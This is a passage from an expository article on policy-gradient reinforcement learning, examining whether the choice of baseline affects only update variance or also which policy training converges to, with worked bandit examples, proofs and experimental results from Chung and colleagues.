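# Whether baselines change what policy-gradient training converges to or only its variance

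## How a policy-gradient update uses a baseline

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a system by trial and error. The system tries an action, the environment or a grader returns a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes that action more or less likely next time. Most versions first subtract a reference level, the baseline, from the reward, so the update depends on whether the action did better or worse than that level. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the usual textbook account, in which the baseline cancels out of the average update and affects only the variance, meaning how widely individual updates scatter around that average. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, argued that the baseline can also determine whether training reaches the best behaviour. Whether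 the baseline changes what training converges to has some importance outside the theory of algorithms, because developers now train language models with these methods and the answer bears on claims about which stable tendencies, or dispositions, training produces.

### Policies, bandits and returns

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The probabilities depend on parameters, which in a modern system are the weights of a neural network. Training affects behaviour only by changing these parameters, which changes the probabilities.

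The simplest setting is the bandit, a problem with a single step and several actions, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. The system chooses an arm and receives a reward, which ends the episode. If it sees some input before choosing, the problem is a contextual bandit. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, mentions language models among the recent applications. They fit this setting because the prompt is the input, the whole answer can count as one action, and a grader scores it once.

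In a multi-step task, each action also changes the situation for the next one, and the reward for a good action may arrive much later. The goal is therefore to maximize the return, which is the total reward from a given moment onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor. Santana calculates that with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

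The value of a situation is the average return a policy earns from it, so it depends on the policy as well as the situation. Santana imagines a situation with three possible continuations, which return 5, 10 and −5. The situation has a value of 0.5 under a policy that follows them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time, and 7.5 under one that follows them 20, 70 and 10 percent of the time. Any baseline that tracks value will therefore change as training changes the policy.

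### The softmax policy and the REINFORCE update

Theorists mostly work with softmax policies. Each action *a* has one parameter θ(*a*), a preference, and its probability is

π(*a*) = exp θ(*a*) / Σ exp θ(*k*),

where the sum runs over all actions *k*. Only differences between preferences matter. Adding 1,000 to every one of them leaves the probabilities as they were, as lecture slides from McGill University (2023) point out. Neural-network policies with a finite set of actions usually end in the same function, according to the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), except that there the preferences are outputs of the network and one weight can affect many of them.

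One of Chung and colleagues' test problems has three arms, which always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The preferences start at 0, 3 and 5, so the policy initially pulls the best arm 0.6 percent of the time, the middle arm 11.8 percent and the worst arm 87.6 percent.

The basic learning rule comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams called it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current notation, after the policy has sampled action *a* and received reward *r*, every parameter moves by

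step size × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a*).

The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action, which is the direction in parameter space that increases that action's probability fastest. Williams allowed the baseline, *b*, to depend on the input and the current parameters, but not on the sampled action. The difference *r* − *b* is the advantage. Many authors use that term only when *b* equals the value of the situation, but the broader sense is more convenient for comparing baselines.

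For a softmax bandit, the update changes the preference for the sampled action *a* by the step size times (*r* − *b*) × (1 − π(*a*)). It changes the preference for every other action *k* in the opposite direction, by the step size times (*r* − *b*) × π(*k*). A positive advantage therefore raises the sampled action's probability and lowers the combined probability of the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

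Suppose the policy in the example samples the middling arm, which pays 0.7. With a baseline of 0, the advantage is +0.7. The preference for the middling arm rises by 0.617 step sizes, while the preference for the worthless arm falls by 0.613 and the preference for the best arm falls by only 0.004. The best arm's probability still rises slightly, because the worthless arm's probability falls so much. With a baseline of 1 and the same policy, action and reward, the advantage is −0.3 and all three preference changes reverse direction. The preference for the middling arm now falls by 0.264 step sizes, and the preference for the worthless arm rises by 0.263.

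The example also shows that without a baseline, updates from nonnegative rewards never lower the probability of the sampled action. Pulling the arm with reward 0 leaves the policy unchanged, so that arm becomes less likely only when an update makes another arm more likely.

In multi-step tasks, the return replaces the reward, and the baseline may depend on the state. Williams also gave a version for episodes that end in one overall reward, which sums the log-probability gradients of all the steps and multiplies the sum by the reward minus the baseline. The setting is much the same when a language model writes an answer token by token and receives one grade for the whole answer.

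### The natural policy gradient

The same change in the parameters can alter the policy a lot in one region of parameter space and very little in another. The natural policy gradient corrects for this. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to parameter changes in each direction.

For a softmax bandit, Chung and colleagues carry out the inversion by hand. The log-probability gradient for sampled action *i* is *e*ᵢ − π, where *e*ᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in place *i* and π is the list of probabilities. The Fisher matrix is *F* = diag(π) − ππᵀ, that is, the probabilities along the diagonal minus the table of their pairwise products. *F* has no inverse in the strict sense, so they look instead for an *x* that solves *Fx* = *e*ᵢ − π. One solution is *x* = *e*ᵢ/π(*i*): the diagonal part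 of *F* turns it into *e*ᵢ, and the other part subtracts π. All the remaining solutions differ from it by a constant added to every entry, which a softmax policy ignores. The update is therefore

θ(*a*) ← θ(*a*) + step size × (*r* − *b*) / π(*a*),

with every other preference left alone.

Dividing by π(*a*) barely changes the update for a common action but greatly enlarges it for a rare one. If the policy samples the best of the same three arms, with no baseline and the step size of 0.025 that Chung and colleagues used in one experiment, the ordinary update raises that arm's preference by about 0.025, and its probability stays at 0.6 percent to one decimal place. The natural update raises the preference by 4.2 and the probability to 29 percent in one step. Any rare action with a positive advantage gets a similarly large increase, even if it is a bad arm, and the baseline determines which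 advantages are positive.

The natural gradient is appealing because it converges quickly when the gradient is exact. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) summarizes the known rates: with the ordinary softmax gradient, the gap to the best policy after *t* steps is proportional to 1/*t*, while with the natural gradient it can shrink exponentially fast. Real training has only sampled gradients, and sampling affects the two updates differently, so a theorem about a baseline under one may not hold under the other. *Reinforcement Learning* presents proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, as a simplification of an earlier method that takes natural-gradient steps of limited size.

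### Whose samples the update uses

Training is on-policy when each update uses actions sampled from the current policy. Each update therefore affects the next one by changing the policy that the next actions are sampled from.

Off-policy training breaks or loosens the loop by taking actions from a separate behaviour policy, which may be an older copy of the current policy or a more exploratory rule. Chung and colleagues consider a behaviour policy that follows the current policy half the time and picks an arm uniformly at random the other half. In the three-armed example, it would pull the best arm about 17 percent of the time instead of 0.6 percent. To keep the average update right, the algorithm must then weight each sample by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This correction is called importance sampling. Each pull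 of the best arm would count for roughly one twenty-ninth of an ordinary sample.

Much practical training is partly on-policy and partly off-policy. PPO, for example, collects a batch of experience and makes several updates from it, so only the first update is strictly on-policy.

### The baselines in use

Four choices recur in the literature.

- **No baseline.** Setting *b* to 0 is the oldest option, and Williams showed that several learning rules from the 1980s were REINFORCE with this choice.
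- **A running average of past rewards.** Williams traces the idea to Richard Sutton's work of 1984 and gives a version that weights recent rewards more heavily, while teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh use the plain mean of all rewards so far.
- **A learned value network, or critic.** A second network trains alongside the policy to predict the return from each situation, and its prediction serves as the baseline.
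- **The mean of a group.** The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of those answers is the baseline for each of them.

The group mean is the newest of these baselines in language-model training, and it spread largely because it requires fewer computing resources. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it there as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which resembles PPO but has no critic. A critic is typically as large as the language model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models that PPO typically has to hold in memory: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy of the policy and the model that assigns rewards. GRPO was still in use in October 2026, when *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) applied it to two agents with the group mean "in place of a learned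 value function".

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a mathematics question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, to get +1 and −1. Without a baseline, the correct answers would still have become more likely, but the wrong ones would have contributed nothing to the update. If all four answers had been correct, subtracting the mean would have made every advantage zero and produced no update, whereas without a baseline all four would have become more likely.

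GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, so it often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Groups typically contain eight or sixteen answers. The mean of a large group is close to the average reward the sampling policy earns on that prompt, which is also what a critic is trained to predict, so both methods approximate the value baseline. But the group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, so it meets Williams's condition only approximately.

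Theorists add a fifth candidate, the minimum-variance baseline, which minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate. It generally differs from the value baseline, and Chung and colleagues note that computing it would usually be infeasible in complex tasks. It is mainly useful for comparison, because if only variance mattered, no other baseline should outperform it.

### Three things a baseline might change

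Asking whether the baseline matters can mean at least three things. The narrowest is whether it changes the expected gradient, which is the average of the updates from every action a fixed policy might sample, weighted by each action's probability. The textbook result about baselines concerns this average, for one policy at one point in training.

A single run samples one action or one batch, updates the policy, and samples again from the changed policy, so it does not follow the average path. In the three-armed example, one pull of the middling arm moved the policy in opposite directions under baselines of 0 and 1, which changed the odds for the next pull accordingly. Chung and colleagues plotted the difference for this bandit. Their plot shows the path of the exact gradient, which is the same under every baseline, surrounded by fifteen sampled runs for each of four baselines.

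The third is the policy at which the run ends. Two baselines could produce different paths that all end at the best arm, one sooner than the other, or they could lead runs to different arms. Because runs are random, a claim about endpoints is about what share of runs under a given baseline end at each policy. In a convergence theorem, the endpoint is the limit after infinitely many steps, but for a developer it is the policy the run has reached when the computing budget runs out, even if more steps would have led to the best arm.

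## The view that a baseline changes only the variance

The view rests on a theorem that a baseline does not change the expected gradient. Its proponents infer that training must converge to the same result under every baseline, so the choice of baseline affects only the variance of the updates. The theorem is correct under its conditions, so the dispute is about whether the inference is valid.

The theorem is intuitive for a bandit. Subtracting 5 from every reward lowers the average reward of every policy by exactly 5, so the best policy is still the best, and a small change to any parameter changes the average reward by as much as before.

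### The proof

When the policy samples action *a*, the baseline contributes −*b* × ∇ log π(*a*) to the update. To get its average contribution, weight each action by its probability and add up. Leaving out the minus sign:

1. Σ π(*a*) × *b* × ∇ log π(*a*) = *b* × Σ π(*a*) × ∇ log π(*a*), because *b* is the same number whichever action the policy samples.
2. This equals *b* × Σ ∇π(*a*), because the gradient of a logarithm is ∇π(*a*) / π(*a*), and the two factors of π(*a*) cancel.
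3. This equals *b* × ∇ Σ π(*a*), because a sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum.
4. This equals *b* × ∇1 = 0, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are.

The baseline term averages to zero whatever the size of *b*, even if it is a million. The baseline may also differ between situations, since the proof applies to each one separately. In a multi-step task, the situation is fixed before the policy picks its next action, so a baseline that depends only on the situation is a constant at that point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* uses the same cancellation to drop rewards that arrived before an action from that action's update, because the action could not have influenced them.

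### What the proof needs

**The samples come from the current policy.** In step 2, one π(*a*) is the probability of sampling the action, and the other is the action's probability under the policy being trained. They cancel only if the two policies are the same or importance sampling corrects exactly for the difference. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the corrected version for language models.

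**The baseline does not depend on the sampled action.** If it did, *b* could not move outside the sum in step 1. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the reward just received makes every advantage zero, so the policy never learns. Milder violations bias the gradient and can produce a worse policy, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026).

**The algorithm applies the update unmodified.** Many algorithms limit, or clip, the importance weights to keep updates stable. Han and Hu point out that under clipping, adding a constant to all rewards changes the average update.

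Later sections cover what happens when these conditions fail. The group mean seems to break the second condition because it includes the reward it is subtracted from, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. In the earlier example of four answers to a mathematics question, the group mean gave advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. A leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other three scores, gives +⅔ and −⅔, so the group mean's advantages are three quarters as large. Han and Hu show that the factor for a group of *G* answers is always (*G* − 1)/*G*, so it acts like a slightly smaller step size. This result applies only to subtracting the mean, not to GRPO's further division by the standard deviation.

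### Where the view comes from

Williams proved the result in 1992 for networks in which each weight may have its own baseline. If all weights share one step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of expected reward. If the step sizes differ, the inner product of the average update and the gradient is still never negative.

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues extended the idea to multi-step tasks with learned value estimates. They observed that any function of the state can be added to those estimates, for the same reason as in step 4 above. According to the paper, the choice of function affects none of its theorems but can substantially affect the variance. They recommended using the best available approximation of the state's value, and added that learning it would not affect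 the "expected evolution" of the policy.

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the view its sharpest statement. They treated the baseline as a control variate, a standard device for estimating averages from random samples. To estimate the average of some quantity *f*, one can subtract a second quantity φ whose average is already known, estimate the average of *f* − φ, and add the known average back. The variance of the difference is

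Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*f*, φ) + Var(φ),

so the trick helps when the two quantities move closely together. The baseline term is a φ whose known average is zero. One is therefore "free to select an arbitrary b(i) with consideration for the variance minimization alone", as Greensmith and colleagues put it. *Reinforcement Learning* still teaches this in 2026, and warns students not to mistake a baseline for an extra reward or a penalty.

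### The minimum-variance baseline

If variance is the only consideration, there is a best baseline, and it takes a few lines to find. Write *g* for ∇ log π(*a*). Because *g* is a list of numbers, "variance" here means the sum of the variances of its entries after multiplication by the advantage. For a given policy,

Var(*b*) = E[‖*g*‖² (*r* − *b*)²] − ‖E[*g r*]‖².

The last term is the squared length of the expected gradient, which does not contain *b*. The first term is a quadratic in *b*, and setting its derivative to zero gives

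*b*\* = E[‖*g*‖² *r*] / E[‖*g*‖²].

This is an average of the rewards in which each action counts in proportion to the squared length of its gradient as well as its probability. Putting *b*\* back into the formula gives the cost of any other choice, which *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) derives in this form:

Var(*b*) = Var(*b*\*) + E[‖*g*‖²] × (*b* − *b*\*)².

The variance is thus a parabola in the baseline with its minimum at *b*\*, so baselines equally far above and below *b*\* give the same variance. Chung and colleagues later used such pairs to look for effects that variance could not explain.

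The value baseline generally differs from *b*\* because it weights rewards by probability alone. Writers on language-model training sometimes equate the two. For example, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the true value function as the baseline that minimizes variance. That is correct when every action's gradient has the same length, or more generally when gradient length and reward are uncorrelated, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

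The three-armed bandit from the previous section is such a case. At the starting policy the average reward is 0.089, because the policy pulls the worthless arm 88 percent of the time. But those pulls barely move the parameters, because the squared length of their gradient is 0.03, compared with 1.54 for the middle arm. Nearly all the noise comes from occasional pulls of the middle arm, which has a reward of 0.7, so the minimum-variance baseline is 0.63. That baseline gives a variance of 0.0013, compared with 0.031 for a baseline of 1 and 0.089 for no baseline. The value baseline reduces the variance by only about a quarter, to 0.066.

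The formula is simple for two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. Let the single parameter be the log-odds of the better action, and let *p* be that action's probability. Sampling the better action moves the parameter by the step size times (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*), and sampling the worse one moves it by the step size times *bp*. The minimum-variance baseline is 1 − *p*, which removes the noise because both moves then equal the step size times *p*(1 − *p*). The value baseline is *p*. If the policy picks the better action 90 percent of the time, the minimum-variance baseline is 0.1 and the value baseline is 0.9.

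Little of this has changed practice. The value is easier to estimate than the minimum-variance baseline, and Williams reported that Dayan, in early simulations, found learning only slightly faster with that baseline than with the mean reward.

### What variance does to a single step

Optimization theory gives a reason to care about variance and, apparently, about nothing else that a baseline affects. Let *J* be the average reward as a function of the parameters θ, and suppose its slope changes by at most *L* per unit of movement. A step of size α along a sampled gradient *g* (which from here on includes the advantage) then achieves at least

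*J*(θ + α*g*) ≥ *J*(θ) + α ∇*J*(θ)·*g* − (*L*α²/2) ‖*g*‖².

The middle term is the gain if the slope stayed constant, and the last is the most that curvature can take away. Now average over the actions the policy might sample. The average of *g* is ∇*J*, and the average of ‖*g*‖² is the squared length of the mean plus the variance. Chung and colleagues quote the resulting bound from a 2018 survey by Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal:

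expected improvement ≥ (α − *L*α²/2) ‖E[*g*]‖² − (*L*α²/2) Var[*g*].

The convergence guarantee depends only on the mean and variance of the gradient estimate. By the theorem, a baseline does not change the mean, so it can affect the guarantee only through the variance, and higher variance slows convergence.

A poor baseline can slow learning considerably. In the two-action problem with *p* at one half, the squared mean of the gradient estimate is 0.0625. Its variance is 0 with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.5625 with a baseline of −1. If each run uses the step size that maximizes its guaranteed improvement, that improvement is ten times as large with the baseline of 0.5 as with the baseline of −1. So someone who holds this view can explain why a good baseline makes a large difference in practice.

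However, this guarantee is only a lower bound, and it covers a single step from a given policy. It does not rule out that two baselines affect training differently over many steps, even if their gradient estimates have the same mean and variance.

### Why small steps lead to the same path

A better argument about the destination comes from stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that follow noisy estimates of a direction.

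Measure the length of training by *T*, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Halving the step size then means taking twice as many steps to cover the same span. After *N* = *T*/α steps, the parameters are

θ_N = θ_0 + α Σ ∇*J*(θ_k) + α Σ ξ_k,

where ξ_k is the noise in step *k*, the sampled gradient minus its mean. Because of the theorem, the baseline appears only in the noise. Each ξ_k averages zero given everything that happened before it, so the noise terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If each has variance at most σ², the variance of the last sum is at most

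α² × *N* × σ² = α*T*σ².

For a fixed *T*, this goes to zero as the step size does, leaving the path of the exact gradient, which is the same for every baseline. A larger batch has a similar effect, since averaging over *B* samples divides the variance by *B*. If the step size is unchanged, runs approach the sequence of exact-gradient steps of that size as *B* grows.

The two-action problem shows how fast this happens. Training starts from even odds and runs for a span of *T* = 10. The exact gradient raises the log-odds of the better action from 0 to 1.86, which raises its probability from 50 to 87 percent. With a baseline of −1, the variance of one sampled gradient never exceeds 0.62. The accumulated noise then has a standard deviation of at most 0.25 at a step size of 0.01, which means 1,000 steps, and at most 0.025 at a step size of 0.0001. A deviation also changes the later gradients,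 which can magnify it, but here by a factor of at most 2.6 at any step size. With a baseline fixed at 0.5, the variance never exceeds 0.016. A run with the baseline of −1 therefore needs steps about forty times smaller to guarantee the same limit on the noise, but both runs approach the same path as the step size shrinks.

The other half of the argument is a convergence proof by Sutton and colleagues. They showed that when updates follow the exact gradient, the gradient of performance converges to zero, provided that rewards and curvature are bounded and that the step sizes shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. The proof covers multi-step tasks and quite general policies, and adding a state-dependent baseline doesn't change it.

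So the view is close to right for training with small steps and large batches over a limited time, and not just about the expected gradient. But one of the argument's two requirements is that the noise is bounded. The ordinary softmax gradient meets this requirement because the length of ∇ log π(*a*) never exceeds √2. The natural gradient may not, because it divides by the probability of the sampled action, which can become arbitrarily small.

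The other requirement is that *T* stays fixed while the step size shrinks. Real training fixes the step size, or a schedule for it, and keeps taking steps. With a constant step size, the bound α*T*σ² grows with every step and eventually becomes too loose to restrict much where the run can be. Convergence theorems let the number of steps go to infinity, so they need a different argument. Chung and colleagues found one for the two-action problem, showing that the ordinary sampled gradient converges to the better action if the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

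### Two steps of one run

With large steps, different baselines give different averages by the second update. This happens in the earlier two-action problem at even odds with a step size of 1.

| Baseline | First move if the better action is sampled | First move if the worse action is sampled | Average first move | Average second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.246 |
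| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.243 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.216 |

All moves are changes in the log-odds of the better action. The first average is 0.25 in every row, as the theorem implies. The second average differs between baselines because the runs have reached different policies by then. The theorem still holds at each of those policies, since the expected move from any given policy is *p*(1 − *p*) under every baseline. With the baseline of 0.5, every run has log-odds of 0.25, where the expected move is 0.246. With the baseline of −1, half the runs have log-odds of 1, where the expected move is 0.197, and half have log-odds of −0.5, where it is 0.235, so the average is 0.216.

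The averages differ only slightly, but individual runs already differ widely. After two steps with the baseline of 0.5, the better action has a probability between 0.61 and 0.63 in every run. With the baseline of −1, 31 percent of runs have sampled the worse action twice, and in those runs the better action has a probability of only 0.29.

The noisier baseline does not always do worse on average. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.1 for the better action, the average second move is 0.0966 with the minimum-variance baseline of 0.9 and 0.0987 with the baseline of −1. When the policy starts this poorly, a few lucky runs jump to where the gradient is much steeper, and their larger second moves more than make up for the smaller ones in the other runs.

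The phrase "expected evolution" from Sutton and colleagues can therefore mean two things. If the algorithm takes the expected update at every step, the policy evolves identically under every baseline. If the algorithm samples its updates and "expected" means the average over many runs, the claim that the baseline doesn't affect the expected evolution is already false at the second step.

### What the theorem leaves open

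The theorem shows that the baseline does not change the average next update from a given policy. The theorem does not establish how often a run will visit each policy, so it does not determine where runs end. Williams acknowledged in 1992 that the analysis "offers no basis for choosing" among baselines and does not by itself predict the algorithm's long-run behavior.

The advice of Greensmith and colleagues to consider only variance requires a further premise, that a baseline affects a run only through the size of the noise. The small-step argument supports this premise when the noise is small enough to average out before it changes the policy much. Otherwise, the noise helps determine which actions the policy samples next, and its direction may matter as well as its size. Two baselines with equal variance could then lead different shares of runs to the best policy. Chung and colleagues set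 out to test this possibility.

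## The view that the baseline decides which policy is reached

Chung and colleagues argued that two baselines can produce updates with the same mean and variance and still lead training to different policies. They supported this with experiments on small problems and proofs about the natural policy gradient. They proved that for one bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can leave a run on the wrong arm forever, while a higher-variance baseline leads to the best arm with probability one. In the 2021 conference version, they called the standard view "too limited" for bandits and reinforcement learning.

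### Two baselines with the same noise

Comparing a low baseline with a high one proves little by itself, because the two usually differ in variance as well as level. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pairs of baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline, *b*\*, which give the updates equal variance at any given policy. They used *b*\* + ε in one set of runs and *b*\* − ε in another, recomputing *b*\* after every update because it depends on the policy. If only the mean and variance of the updates mattered, both versions would reach each final policy in the same share of runs.

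The variances match when both are measured at the same policy. Once the two sets of runs have moved towards different policies, their variances can differ again, but a difference in variance cannot have caused them to separate in the first place.

The earlier two-action problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a probability *p* of the better action, shows what else can differ. Under the natural gradient, sampling the better action moves its log-odds by the step size times (1 − *b*)/*p*, and sampling the worse action moves them by the step size times *b*/(1 − *p*). The average move equals the step size under every baseline. If *p* is 0.1 and the step size is 1, the minimum-variance baseline is 0.9, and baselines 1.5 above and below it give these moves:

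| Baseline | Better action sampled (10%) | Worse action sampled (90%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | −14 | +2.67 | +1 | 25 |
| −0.6 | +16 | −0.67 | +1 | 25 |

With the low baseline, nine samples out of ten make the worse action more likely, and the average update favors the better action only because the tenth sample produces a very large step toward it. With the high baseline, nine samples out of ten make the better action more likely, and the rare large step is toward the worse one. The two sets of updates are mirror images around the same average, so their variances are equal.

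### Committal and non-committal behaviour

Training applies one of these updates at a time and then samples from the changed policy. When the baseline is low, most advantages are positive, so an update usually raises the probability of the sampled action whether or not it was good. The policy then samples that action more often, and each repetition raises its probability further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour.

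A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so updates usually make the policy less likely to repeat the action it just took. Chung and colleagues call this non-committal behaviour. It may slow convergence, but it makes a run less likely to get stuck on a suboptimal policy.

The baseline therefore works as a hidden exploration setting. To keep a policy exploring, developers often add a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's probabilities, but this bonus changes the objective. Raising the baseline can also keep entropy high, without changing the objective or the expected gradient.

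A baseline above *b*\* is called optimistic, because using it is like assuming the policy should already get more reward, and a baseline below *b*\* is called pessimistic. Which label applies depends on the current policy, so the same baseline can be pessimistic early in a run and optimistic later.

### The three-armed experiment

In their main bandit experiment, Chung and colleagues used the natural gradient with a step size of 0.025 on the earlier three-armed problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting policy that rarely pulls the best arm. They ran it fifteen times with each of four baselines: *b*\*, *b*\* + ½, *b*\* − ½ and the value baseline.

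Some runs with the lowered baseline, and some with *b*\* itself, quickly began choosing the middle arm almost every time and kept doing so. Every run with the raised baseline stayed fairly close to the path of the exact gradient and ended at the best arm. Every run with the value baseline also reached the best arm, but slowly.

The levels of the four baselines help explain this. For the natural gradient, *b*\* weights each arm's reward by 1/π(*a*), so the rarest arms count most. The best arm is the rarest at the start, so *b*\* is close to 1. The exact gradient then shifts probability from the worthless arm to the middle arm before the best arm takes over, and the middle arm's probability peaks at 71 percent. By that point the worthless arm is the rarest, and *b*\* is much lower.

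| Baseline | Level at the start | Level when the middle arm peaks | Where the 15 runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*\* − ½ | 0.48 | −0.17 | Some on the middle arm |
| *b*\* | 0.98 | 0.33 | Some on the middle arm |
| *b*\* + ½ | 1.48 | 0.83 | All on the best arm |
| Value | 0.09 | 0.70 | All on the best arm |

At the peak, a baseline of −0.17 makes every arm, even the worthless one, more likely when the policy samples it. A baseline of 0.33 still reinforces the middle arm, which the policy samples most. With a baseline of 0.83, only the best arm has a positive advantage.

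Fifteen runs are too few to estimate how often each baseline fails, but a repeat with forty runs per baseline showed the same pattern. The effect depends heavily on the starting policy. When Chung and colleagues gave the middle and worthless arms equal preferences of 3, fewer runs failed. From a uniform start, *b*\* and the value baseline both did very well, and only the lowered baseline left runs on the wrong arm. With the raised baseline, every run identified the best arm, but returns varied more than under *b*\*. Smaller step sizes also weakened the effect, as expected from the small-step argument for the variance-only view.

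With the ordinary gradient, the baseline mainly changed the speed of learning. At a step size of 0.5 and from a uniform start, some runs with the lowered baseline had not reached the best arm when training stopped, while all the others had. From a start that gave each inferior arm a probability of about 49 percent, a few runs with *b*\* also had not reached it by the end of training. These runs may not have been stuck permanently, since *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the best arm even without a baseline.

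The difference in speed does not always appear either. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) reports an experiment with the ordinary gradient on a bandit with the same three rewards. The minimum-variance baseline had lower variance than the value baseline, and using a separate baseline for each parameter lowered it further, yet all of them converged at the same rate. This result does not support the idea that less variance means faster learning, but it is also a case in which the choice of baseline made no visible difference to learning.

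### How a run can stay on the wrong arm forever

A finite experiment can't show whether a run is stuck forever or just slow. Chung and colleagues therefore turned to the two-action problem, where they could prove that some runs never recover. They first did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, using the natural gradient and a fixed baseline of −1. At the smallest step size, 5 percent of runs settled on the worse action, compared with 14 percent at the middle one and 22 percent at the largest.

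Their Proposition 1 covers any fixed baseline below zero and any constant step size α. It establishes a positive probability that a run picks the worse action at every step, forever, while the log-odds of the better action fall to minus infinity. If the log-odds start at θ₀, and θ₀ is not above zero, that probability is at least

(1 − exp(θ₀)) × (1 − exp(θ₀ + α*b*))^(−1/(α*b*)).

The proof follows a single unlucky streak:

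1. Since the baseline is negative, even a reward of 0 gives a positive advantage. Each pull of the worse arm lowers the log-odds of the better one by α|*b*|/(1 − *p*), which is always more than α|*b*|.
2. The log-odds therefore fall at least linearly with the number of pulls, and the probability of the better arm shrinks at least exponentially.
3. The probability that the streak never ends is the infinite product (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, where *p*ₜ is the probability of the better arm after *t* pulls. Such a product stays above zero if the *p*ₜ have a finite sum, and exponentially shrinking numbers do.

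If the log-odds start above zero, a finite streak with positive probability can first bring them below zero. The argument also requires *p*ₜ to shrink fast enough that its sum over time is finite. If *p*ₜ shrank only in proportion to 1/*t*, the sum would be infinite and the policy would eventually try the better arm. This is why later theorists measure a "committal rate".

The numbers can be large. Suppose the log-odds start at −1, so that the better action has a probability of 27 percent, and let the step size be 1 and the baseline −1. The bound is then (1 − exp(−1)) × (1 − exp(−2)), or about 0.55. Multiplying the probabilities directly gives a somewhat higher figure:

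| Pull | Log-odds before the pull | Probability of the worse action | Probability of the streak so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | −2.37 | 0.914 | 0.668 |
| 3 | −3.46 | 0.970 | 0.648 |
| 4 | −4.49 | 0.989 | 0.641 |
| 5 | −5.50 | 0.996 | 0.638 |

The last column levels off at about 0.64, so nearly two runs in three never try the better action. Most of the risk comes in the first two pulls. The bound is lower because the proof understates each fall in the log-odds as α|*b*| and replaces a sum with an integral.

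Averaged over all runs, the log-odds of the better action still rise by exactly 1 at every step. If the better action's probability has reached 0.001 in a run and the run samples that action, its log-odds jump by 2,000. A few such jumps are enough to offset all the runs that move steadily the wrong way, so the average parameter converges to the best policy even though many individual runs do not.

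The probability of an unbroken losing streak depends strongly on the step size. If both actions start out equally likely, it is 41 percent at a step size of 1 but about 0.2 percent at 0.1. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, found a related pattern in a task with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. When the step size was above its best value, the policy's entropy often collapsed early and its performance stayed poor for a long time. This happened with REINFORCE and PPO, including with neural networks. Their results support the account of premature commitment, but they varied the step size and not the baseline, so they did not test whether a higher baseline would have prevented it.

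Proposition 1 does not contradict the convergence theorems, because they assume bounded noise. Here the variance of the sampled natural gradient is (1 − *p* − *b*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, unless *b* is exactly 1 − *p*. Someone who thinks baselines matter only through variance could therefore still attribute the failure to noise. The minimum-variance baseline, which removes all noise in this problem, guarantees success. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 also guarantees it, because both possible updates are then upward by at least a fixed amount.

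### The sharp change at a perturbation of 1

Chung and colleagues answer that defence in Proposition 2 by changing the level of the baseline while holding the variance equal. They keep the same problem but set the baseline to *b*\* + ε, which equals 1 − *p* + ε. The better action's log-odds then change by α(1 − ε/*p*) when it is sampled and by α(1 + ε/(1 − *p*)) when the worse action is sampled. They found that the outcome depends on ε as follows.

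When ε is below −1, a run can converge to the worse arm. At every policy, pulling the worse arm lowers the log-odds of the better one by at least α(|ε| − 1), so the streak argument from Proposition 1 applies again.

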